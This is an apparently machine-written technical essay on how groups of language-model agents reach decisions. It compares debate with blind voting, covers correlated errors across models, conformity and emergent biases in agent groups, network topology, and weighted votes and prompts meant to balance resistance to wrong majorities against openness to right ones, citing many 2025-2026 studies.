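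Mathematicians use the term martingale for a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can drift far above or below 60%, and early answers affect it most because each new ball changes the proportions more when the urn holds few balls. The average over many debates stays near 60%.

A vote doesn't have this limit. If five agents are each right 60% of the time independently, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they first debate by copying random members until all agree, the group is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single agent.

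The argument assumes that a right answer attracts no more support than a wrong one held by equally many agents. Results from *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) allow a rough test. The paper compares majority votes before and after two rounds of debate, on questions of common sense, academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table covers its groups of three copies of the same model. All the models are small, and newer ones have overtaken them.

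| Model and task | One agent alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, common sense | 41.6% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 34.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, common sense | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
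| GPT-4o mini, common sense | 74.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, mathematics | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

If agents only copy one another, the vote after debate should fall between the values in the first two columns. Llama's results do on all three tasks, so copying could explain its losses without any special weakness for bad arguments. Mistral's results fall outside that range in both directions. On MMLU, the group scored almost 10 points below a single agent, which copying alone can't explain, so wrong answers must have been more persuasive than right ones. In mathematics, the group scored above the earlier vote, but by little more than the margin of error. GPT-4o mini's differences are too small to interpret.

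Seven more groups mixed the models. Across all ten groups and three tasks, debate lowered accuracy in 21 comparisons and raised it in nine. It lowered accuracy for every group on the common-sense task. On average, accuracy fell 3.4 points on each of common sense and MMLU, and rose 0.3 points in mathematics.

Wynn and colleagues report that models often switched from right to wrong answers in response to their peers. In a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 40% before debate to 28% after. So at least 12 of every 40 group verdicts that were right before the debate were wrong afterwards, and more if the debate also corrected some wrong ones.

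Harmful revisions can easily outweigh beneficial ones when a group starts out mostly right. If a is the share of verdicts that are right before discussion, h the share of those that turn wrong, and b the share of wrong verdicts that turn right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

If a group is right 75% of the time before discussion, discussion improves its accuracy only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate at which it overturns right ones.

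### The case for discussion

Defenders of debate can answer that agents exchange reasons as well as votes. A model may recognise a correct proof that it could not have produced, in which case a right answer with its reasons beats an equally popular wrong one. Wynn and colleagues cite Du and colleagues (2023), who found that debate improved arithmetic and strategic reasoning. They also cite two methods from 2025 that train some agents to propose answers and others to criticise them. Both methods beat ordinary debate.

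Wynn and colleagues' results for mixed groups offer limited support. Debate improved the mathematics score of one GPT-4o mini agent and two Llama agents from 88.4% to 92.8%, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 93.2%. A group with one agent of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU, where GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. Of the six mixed-group results that improved, only one was higher than the strongest member's score alone, by 1.4 points.

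The hidden-profile experiments are stronger evidence. When GPT-4.1 agents each held only some of the facts, about 1% were right at the start and 20% at the end. Copying can't explain this rise, because almost no agents had the right answer to begin with. The martingale argument doesn't apply when messages contain evidence that the receiver lacks.

Discussion also helped when every agent already had all the facts, raising accuracy from 43.3% to 68.9%. A vote among four agents answering independently could have raised it to at most about 53%, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The gain beyond that may have come from time to think, since each agent wrote 15 messages before its final choice and none before its first. Letting one agent reason alone at the same length would test this explanation.

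The same doubt applies to the 2026 debate study by Xu and colleagues, in which a group with one strong agent did better than that agent alone.

The task and the decision rule also affect the result. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways for debating agents to reach a decision, keeping everything else the same. Voting rules did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks, while consensus rules, which require a set level of agreement, did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks. This is possibly because voting preserves different lines of reasoning, while requiring agreement makes agents recheck doubtful facts. However, the advantage on knowledge tasks is small, and consensus rules also reward agents for giving in.

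### What to share and when to stop

Kaesberg and colleagues found that more rounds of discussion before the vote lowered accuracy. Wynn and colleagues found that many groups did worse as the debate went on, especially on common-sense and MMLU questions. One of the models in Ni and Zou's debates also did worse as the debate went on. Long discussions can still be useful when evidence is scattered among the agents, as in the hidden-profile tasks, but the agents spend much of that time finding out what the others know.

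A builder can save that time by having agents share evidence before they share opinions. GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts did better before any discussion than agents with partial facts did after 15 rounds, and discussion improved their results further. If the documents are short enough, a program can give all of them to every agent. Otherwise, each agent can first list the facts in its own documents, including those that seem unimportant, and cite the passage for each. The prompt should tell agents that they have different documents, which Li and colleagues' agents did not know.

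Sharing evidence can also spread a distraction, as the summary of reports did in the *POIROT* experiment. A blind vote taken before the exchange can't be affected by a distraction spread this way. On a panel like the contract one, where each batch of letters is useful by itself, that vote may be all the company needs.

For cases that do need discussion, the available results support one exchange of evidence, one round of replies and a vote. Another round is worthwhile if the last one produced a new fact, a failed calculation or a passage that contradicts a claim. Agreement is a poor signal to stop, because agents that copy one another also agree. Requiring agents to continue until they are unanimous is no better, because it gives the largest faction more rounds to win over the rest.

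The builder can check this choice on past cases with known answers by recording the group's verdict before and after each round and looking only at the cases where it changed. If a round changes 20 verdicts and at least 15 of the changes are improvements, chance alone would produce a result that good only about 2% of the time. If the split is closer to ten and ten, the round adds computation without a clear gain in accuracy, and the builder can drop it.

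## Choosing how many agents, how alike they are and who sees whom

A blind vote stops agents from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake for the same reason. If the contract panel consists of eleven copies of one language model, and that model misreads a common legal phrase, the panel will probably be unanimously wrong. To limit this risk, a builder can change the number of agents and the models they run on. If the agents interact, the builder can also choose which of them see each other's answers.

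### What a vote from a similar agent is worth

Suppose we score each agent 1 on every question it gets wrong and 0 on every question it gets right. The correlation r between two agents' scores is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. For n agents with an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average score would vary as much as the group's. If each agent's score has variance v, the average of n independent scores has variance v/n, while the average of n scores with correlation r between each pair has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. For eleven agents with r = 0.5, the effective number is 11/6, or about 1.8.

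| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 11 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 101 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number of agents stays below 1/r no matter how many join, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand agents are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how often a majority will be right. Suppose two panels each have eleven agents, every agent is right 70% of the time, and r is about 0.5. In the first panel, all the agents give the same answer on half of the cases and err independently on the rest, so the majority is right 81% of the time. In the second, 70% of the cases are easy, and each agent gets them right 91% of the time. The other 30% are misleading, and each agent gets them right only 21% of the time. This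 panel's majority is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent, because it is nearly always wrong on the misleading cases. Copies of one model probably behave more like the second panel.

Giving each agent different letters lowers r, because an unrepresentative batch misleads only the agent that reads it. Different letters don't prevent a misreading that all the agents share.

### How often different models make the same mistake

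In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 91% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%.

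The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A builder would have to know in advance which model was best, but the extra members still added little to the panel's accuracy.

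*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shops. Hossain and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They compared five small open-weight models, each run with two prompts, against three of the strongest models of mid-2026.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
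| 21 combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strong models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies did not help. Across all the strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models share more errors. But it also found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. *SynthAVE* found a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between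 families.

Some of the overlap in strong models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three judges with a measured error rate of 8% would have errors correlated at about 0.3, even if they otherwise erred independently. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined estimation questions on which 15 models agreed with one another but not with the key. Only four of these could be checked independently, and in all four the models were right and the key was wrong.

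On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also count how often models pick the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Such a rate does not by itself show that the models reason similarly, since one wrong option may be tempting to any reader. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusted for each model's habits in choosing wrong options and still found that GPT-4.1 shared more wrong answers than expected with two of three Claude models, though the comparison covered only 46 questions. For someone building a group of agents, the cause of shared errors matters less than their effect, because a wrong option that most models choose wins the vote whatever the cause.

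### Larger groups can create a preference

Adding agents that vote without seeing each other's answers does little harm beyond the cost, provided they are accurate enough, but adding agents that interact can change what the group prefers. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a naming game with no right answer. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told to seek agreement across the whole group.

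Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, with one model per group. They recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups without querying the model at every turn. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves.

In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. It amplified some: a word that agents slightly favoured at the start won far more often than that preference would suggest. It created others from nothing. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups increasingly settled on "African" as they grew:

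| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Interaction also reversed some preferences. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because the initial preference governs only an agent's first choice. Later choices depend on what the agent remembers, and it may switch to one word more readily than to the other.

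In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can decide which word wins, but in a large group they average out and the group settles on the word the model tends to move toward. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Repeated runs of a large group can therefore all produce the same result even though it came from interaction between the agents. It is unknown whether this also happens when agents have evidence and there is a right answer. Flint and colleagues did not test groups that mix models.

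### When a debate turns one-sided

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a model from the physics of magnets to work out when a slight bias becomes a consensus. Agents choose between two options and revise their choices each round after seeing the others'. If m is again the first option's share minus the other's, its expected value in the next round is

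tanh((λ × z × m + b) / T)

Here λ is how strongly agents conform, z is the number of other agents each one sees, b is their bias toward the first option and T is the sampling temperature. The ratio λz/T plays the same role as β, which is how strongly agents follow the majority in the earlier calculation of group behaviour from one agent.

Suppose b/T is 0.05, so an agent uninfluenced by others picks the first option 52.5% of the time. If λz/T is 0.5, a large group that starts evenly split settles with 55% of its agents choosing the first option. If λz/T is 1.5, about 94% do. The change from mixed to one-sided outcomes happens around λz/T = 1. It is abrupt in a very large group and gradual in a debate among three to ten agents, where chance matters more.

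Okawa tested this on choices between two letters and on assigning jobs to a man's or a woman's name. At low temperatures, even weak biases grew until nearly all the agents agreed, often within a few rounds. When GPT-4.1 Nano agents built stock portfolios together, low temperatures also strengthened their preference for American shares and worsened their returns.

Mixing models weakened the effect. As Okawa varied the bias, the final lead ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three agents running on the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek), and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. Each model has its own bias and tipping point, so one may follow a small majority when another does not. Averaging their responses gives a flatter curve, which can leave the group partly divided. Mixing temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in the portfolio task and in a task judging chatbot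 answers. But those temperatures were all between 1.3 and 1.7, so the benefit may not hold at ordinary settings.

The model fits some results poorly. Okawa's estimates of λ for GPT models were negative, meaning that agents moved away from the majority, which is hard to reconcile with the one-sided groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents. The formula also implies that doubling the number of visible agents doubles the pressure to conform, but other researchers' measurements do not support this.

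### Groups that cannot leave a position

Those measurements come from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposing opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which one it supported. They did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, ranging from pizza or pasta to gun control. An agent chose the first opinion with probability

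½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

where h is its bias toward that opinion. A group can get stuck against its own bias if β is above 1 and h is small enough. For β = 2, the limit on h is about 0.27. With h = 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, the group stays there, with about 94% supporting it. Further rounds don't help, because each agent that reconsiders sees the same large majority.

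Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to the first. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", almost every group stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy from any starting split. By the formula, groups could get stuck on over 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

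De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents well aligned alone can be misaligned together. However, they inferred h from choices agents made while seeing others' opinions, so h describes how an agent leans when the group is evenly split. Flint and colleagues' reversals show that this may differ from what the agent would say alone. De Marzo and colleagues' agents also had no evidence to weigh and no memory, and they answered with reasoning switched off or at its minimum.

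As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed stable or rose slightly, while the bias shrank. Larger groups are therefore at least as likely to get stuck. Flint and colleagues found that large groups reliably choose one word, but their agents started without a majority to follow, so the two findings are compatible.

Agents can also influence a group after they are removed. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents, added 35 that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, the group kept its new opinion. On the energy question, it returned to its original position even after exposure to 225 such agents. Because removing a faulty agent may not undo its influence, a builder who finds one in a discussion should restart from the blind votes.

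### Fewer links between agents

If every agent sees every other, an early mistake reaches the whole group at once. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested sparser arrangements by having seven agents judge whether 448 claims from a fact-checking website were true. Each agent saw between two and six of the others. After each round, a program combined each agent's judgment with its neighbours', using the agents' stated confidence and a fixed weight for the agent's own view.

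These are the results for GPT-4o, which was right 70% of the time alone:

| Others each agent sees | Accuracy, own weight 0.75 | Rounds to agree | Accuracy, own weight 0.25 | Rounds to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 5.1 | 73% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.1 | 74% | 5.4 |
| 6 | 85% | 3.4 | 77% | 4.6 |

Groups with more links agreed sooner and were more accurate on average. They also made more high-confidence errors, especially when agents gave their own view little weight. The accuracy gains are uncertain because Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine percentage points. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B showed similar trends.

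The program's formula explains part of the faster agreement. It adds up the neighbours' judgments instead of averaging them, so an agent's own view counts for less as it gains neighbours. With an own weight of 0.75 and equal confidence, that view makes up 60% of the total with two neighbours and 33% with six. But agents also agreed sooner with more neighbours when the formula gave neighbours no weight, taking 2.9 rounds with six neighbours and 5.0 with two. The agents still read their neighbours' reports in the prompt, so reading more reports must have influenced the judgments themselves.

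Sparse links slow the spread of right answers as well as wrong ones. If the eleven agents on the contract panel sat in a ring and each saw only its two neighbours, a decisive letter would take five rounds to reach the agents farthest away. If every agent saw all the others, it would take one. The delay is useful if agents gather more evidence in the meantime or a builder uses the time to notice that different parts of the group disagree, but otherwise the group may make the same mistake later.

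In some groups, who sees whom hardly matters. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that populations of four out of eight models, including Qwen2.5 7B, came to agree confidently on false claims however the network connected them. Each exchange moved agents slightly toward belief, and these shifts added up until belief had spread through the whole population. Populations of the smaller Qwen2.5 3B and of Llama 8B did not do this. Builders should therefore check which way a model drifts in short exchanges before rearranging who sees whom.

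### Agents that trust their own kind

In a group of different models, agents may give some peers more weight than others. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers and varied only the peers' labels. The peers were labelled as AI or human, as members of the agent's own model family or GPT models, or as members of an arbitrary "Group Blue" or "Group Green".

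| Label on the wrong majority | Agents that adopted its answer | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Agent's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The effects varied by label. The meaningless colours reduced outsiders' influence the most, to 4.2%. Peers from another model family also had less influence (6.9%), but the increase for peers from an agent's own family was not statistically significant. Labelling the majority as human made no significant difference compared with no label. With reasoning, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

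One peer who gave the right answer did not reliably help. Agents followed the wrong majority even more often, 21.4% of the time, when the majority came from their own group and the dissenter from the other group. The rate fell to 5.2% when the groups were reversed. A correction from a different vendor's model could therefore make agents more likely to follow a wrong majority if the prompt names the vendor.

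The majority was wrong in every trial, so resistance to outsiders looks like an advantage here. But if agents discount outsiders regardless of what they say, they will also miss outsiders' correct answers. Removing names and model labels from shared answers is a simple precaution, although agents may still recognise a familiar style.

Han and colleagues report a related bias in a group where one central agent reads the others' judgments and decides. A GPT-4o centre matched its GPT-4o members 88% of the time and its Llama 3.3 members 76%. They suggest that the centre is more receptive to reasoning like its own. But two copies of GPT-4o would agree more often than GPT-4o and Llama even if neither read the other's answers. A test with hidden or swapped reports would separate this effect from shared errors.

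### Weak members and weighted votes

A varied panel can lose more from weak members than it gains from their independence. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of the three is right 86.8% of the time, so the strong agent does better alone. The weaker agents would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to beat it.

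Hossain and colleagues found both sides of this trade-off. On one dataset, adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%. Part of the small gain may come from having an odd number of voters, eleven instead of six, since tied votes counted as errors. On a second dataset, where the strong models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the same three models.

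Weighted votes allow weaker agents to contribute without overruling better ones. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if agents err independently given the true answer, the best weight for an agent with accuracy x on a question with K options is

ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

For yes-or-no questions, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two of the weaker agents have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outvote the stronger one, but three can. If all the agents are equally accurate, as in a panel of identical copies, the weights are equal and an ordinary majority vote is already the best rule.

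Estimating accuracy normally requires cases with known answers, but Ai and colleagues also propose methods that use only how often agents agree. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and err independently. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, and each is better than chance, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. Ai and colleagues report that their methods consistently beat majority voting on academic questions, comparisons of chatbot answers and a maternal health dataset.

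This calculation fails badly when agents share errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies that are right on the same 70% of questions. B and C always agree with each other, and each agrees with A 66% of the time, so the calculation gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and A only 66%. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to agents whose errors are not independent, but a builder should at least remove obvious copies before estimating weights from agreement.

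Even well-chosen weights recover only part of the accuracy a panel loses to shared errors. In Kohli's tests, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. One reason is that models can all err in the same direction. In the study of estimation questions, all 15 models guessed too high for quantities below a million and too low for those above a billion, so no weighted average could remove the bias.

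A builder who has past cases with known answers can start with the best single model and add another only if the larger panel does better on cases not used to choose the models or set the weights. For yes-or-no verdicts, the comparison depends only on cases where the panel and the single model disagree. If they disagree on 30 cases, the panel should be right on at least 20, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

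## Getting agents to resist a wrong majority and heed a right one

Agents that read one another's answers have to decide when to give up their own, however a builder chooses the members of the panel. An agent can't learn from its peers if it never changes its answer, but it adds nothing to the group if it always adopts theirs.

Suppose one agent on the contract panel gives the final verdict after reading the others' votes. On 100 past cases, this agent was right 70 times when it worked alone, and the majority of the others was right 80 times. Only the others were right in 20 cases, only the agent was right in 10, and both were wrong in 10. With b and h again as the rates of beneficial and harmful revision, the earlier sum for discussions becomes

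change in right verdicts = (cases where only the peers are right) × b − (cases where only the agent is right) × h

If the agent adopts the others' right answer 60% of the time and gives up its own right answer 40% of the time, it gains 12 correct verdicts and loses 4, bringing the total to 78. If the builder then adds a prompt telling the agent to stand firm, and both rates fall by half, the agent gains 6 and loses 2, and the total drops to 74. A tester who showed the agent only wrong majorities would see harmful revision fall from 40% to 20% and conclude that the prompt worked.

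Ignoring the others would give 70 right verdicts, and always following them would give 80. An agent that gives in equally often to right and wrong majorities will score between 70 and 80, no matter how often it gives in. To score above 80, it has to tell right majorities from wrong ones, and even then it can reach at most 90.

### Prompts that ask for independence

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tried two prompts on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B, which newer models have long since surpassed. The agent answered reasoning and language puzzles after six scripted peers had answered. The peers were right in earlier rounds and wrong on the last question in a "trust" version, and wrong in earlier rounds but right on the last question in a "doubt" version. The independence rate is the share of questions the agent got right both alone and in the two versions.

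One prompt, which described the agent as an independent thinker, raised the independence rate from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen. The other, which asked the agent to double-check its answer, raised Llama's rate to 68.5% but hardly changed Qwen's.

Llama's large gain came partly from rejecting correct peers less often. In the doubt version, it had abandoned 69.9% of its right answers when its peers gave the same answers, and double-checking cut this to 35.2%. In the trust version, double-checking made Qwen give up more of its right answers, raising the share from 30.5% to 45.0%.

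The independent persona also made both models less likely to accept a correction from peers who were right. This is a loss in the sum above, but Weng and colleagues count it as lower conformity, although they note that following correct peers can be useful.

### Measuring both kinds of revision

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used one experiment to measure how often models resist a wrong majority and how often they heed a right one. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then answered them again after reading the answers of six scripted peers, who gave no reasons. The models could still see their own first answers.

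| Model | Gave up a right answer when all six peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all six peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

Qwen almost always copied its peers, while Gemma seldom followed them. Three of the four models made harmful revisions more often than beneficial ones.

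Qu and colleagues report a much wider gap, because they compare each rate with the rate under a split panel, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision by only 19. The comparison is uneven, though, because moving from the split panel to a unanimous one adds three votes for the right answer but at least five for a wrong one. The questions a model first gets wrong are also harder, as Qu and colleagues point out, which may explain some of the gap.

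Some revisions had nothing to do with the peers' answers. When all six peers said only that they were unsure, the models changed 25% of their answers, and Mistral and Llama changed 44%.

The sum leaves out switches from one wrong answer to another. In the experiment, when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer switched to it 57% of the time. These switches don't change accuracy, but they make the shared mistake harder to outvote.

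Qu and colleagues then tested two common remedies. In the first, the model reasoned step by step before both of its answers. In the second, it reflected on the whole conversation after its second answer and could revise once more. The last two columns of this table show the results of the calculation for 100 cases in which the agent disagrees with its unanimous peers and one side is right.

| Prompt | Harmful revision | Beneficial revision | Net gain if peers are right in 50 | Net gain if peers are right in 75 |
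|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.9% | 52.7% | −5.6 | +23.6 |
| Step by step | 36.5% | 32.5% | −2.0 | +15.3 |
| Reflect, then revise | 41.2% | 33.4% | −3.9 | +14.7 |

Both prompts reduce the damage when the peers are right only half the time, but an agent that ignored its peers would do even better. When the peers are right three times out of four, each prompt reduces the group's right answers by more than eight per hundred disagreements.

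The two prompts seem to fail for different reasons. With step-by-step reasoning, the model's first chain of reasoning stays in the conversation and supports its first answer, right or wrong. The share of wrong answers that models kept when six peers gave the right answer rose from 27% to 50%. Reflection mostly sent models back to their first answer, which undid 48% of harmful revisions but also 30% of beneficial ones.

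### Twenty-three models and one trade-off

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest test of such remedies, on 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026. Resistance is the share of a model's right answers that it keeps when four peers agree on a wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when four peers agree on the right one.

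The questions came from MMLU, from a larger version of the GPQA science set, and from SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers without offering options. Without any remedy, resistance averaged 75% on MMLU, 41% on GPQA and 18% on SimpleQA, while receptivity averaged 60%, 70% and 94% respectively. The models sensibly relied more on their peers for questions they knew less about.

The table gives the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, in percentage points.

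| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| "Focus only on the question" | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Confident, independent persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reconsider before answering | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Change only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
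| Reason step by step | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, the first five remedies and the untreated models fell close to a single downward-sloping line for each set of questions. They wrote the fifth prompt themselves to escape this trade-off, but it failed. Their explanation is that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look the same in the prompt, so an instruction can change how much the model relies on its peers but can't make it rely on the right ones.

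On MMLU, asking a model to reconsider lowers its receptivity by about 1.9 points for each point of resistance it gains. Asking therefore improves accuracy only if cases where the agent alone is right are at least 1.9 times as common as cases where only the peers are right. That can happen when a strong agent reads weak peers' answers, but not when the peers' majority is as accurate as the agent.

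The design may make these prompts look less effective than they are. For the first five remedies, most models had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, so a model told to reconsider had no room to do so. The prompts also didn't show the model the answer it had given alone, although one of them told it not to change that answer without a reason. Ni and Zou found that hiding an agent's first answer can greatly alter its behaviour.

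Lucky guesses also affect how often a wrong majority overturns right answers. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that about 12% of the right answers on MMLU, and up to 57% on GPQA, were guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Four wrong peers overturned 23% of all right answers on MMLU and 55% on GPQA, but 15% and 34% of those that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer.

The choice of model mattered far more than any prompt. Four wrong peers overturned 84% of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's right answers on MMLU and 2% of Yi-1.5-34B's. More accurate models lost fewer of their right answers, but size didn't predict the difference. Even Yi lost 63% of its right answers on SimpleQA, so a builder can't assume that a model steady on one kind of question will be steady on another.

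### Where reasoning helped

Results with step-by-step reasoning fell off the line only on MMLU. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that mostly require recall.

| Subjects | Resistance, no remedy | Resistance, with reasoning | Receptivity, no remedy | Receptivity, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
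| Can be worked out | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| Mostly recall | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

Both gains in the first row were statistically significant, but neither change in the second row was. Reasoning can't produce the answers to SimpleQA questions. It can often produce the answers to GPQA questions, but these models averaged only 37% on them, and a failed derivation gives no evidence about the answer.

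Hussain and Nielbo decided how to divide the subjects after they had seen the pattern across question sets, so the result still needs a test on new questions. A rater who knew only their written rule sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so they applied the rule consistently.

The higher receptivity here may be due to models solving the questions themselves rather than accepting more corrections from peers. They gave their first answers without reasoning, and a model that reasons will get some of those questions right with no peers present. The experiment didn't test reasoning without peers, so it can't separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters for the group's accuracy, since the agent ends up with the right answer either way.

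This also suggests why the same kind of prompt lowered beneficial revision in Qu and colleagues' experiment. Their models had already reasoned before giving their first answer, so reasoning again in the second round mostly reproduced the old argument, whereas in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment the reasoning was new. Hussain and Nielbo recommend that an agent work out the answer before it sees its peers' answers, which protects its independence, but Qu and colleagues' results suggest that such an agent may then keep a faulty derivation.

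### Training agents among unreliable peers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, compared prompts with training on five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. An agent saw how its peers had answered in earlier rounds, then read their answers to a new question. Each peer repeated the agent's own answer, gave a tempting alternative, or gave an unlikely one. When the agent's own answer was wrong, peers of the third kind gave the right answer.

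Song and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why the models lost accuracy among peers, and conclude that models lose more right answers than they gain. But the peers were right only about a third of the time, whether or not the agent was right, so almost any agent that listened to them would lose accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B adopted the right answer 67% to 73% of the time when peers gave it, depending on the peers' history, and gave up its own right answers to opposing peers 26% to 49% of the time. This model would have gained accuracy among peers who were right in half of all disagreements.

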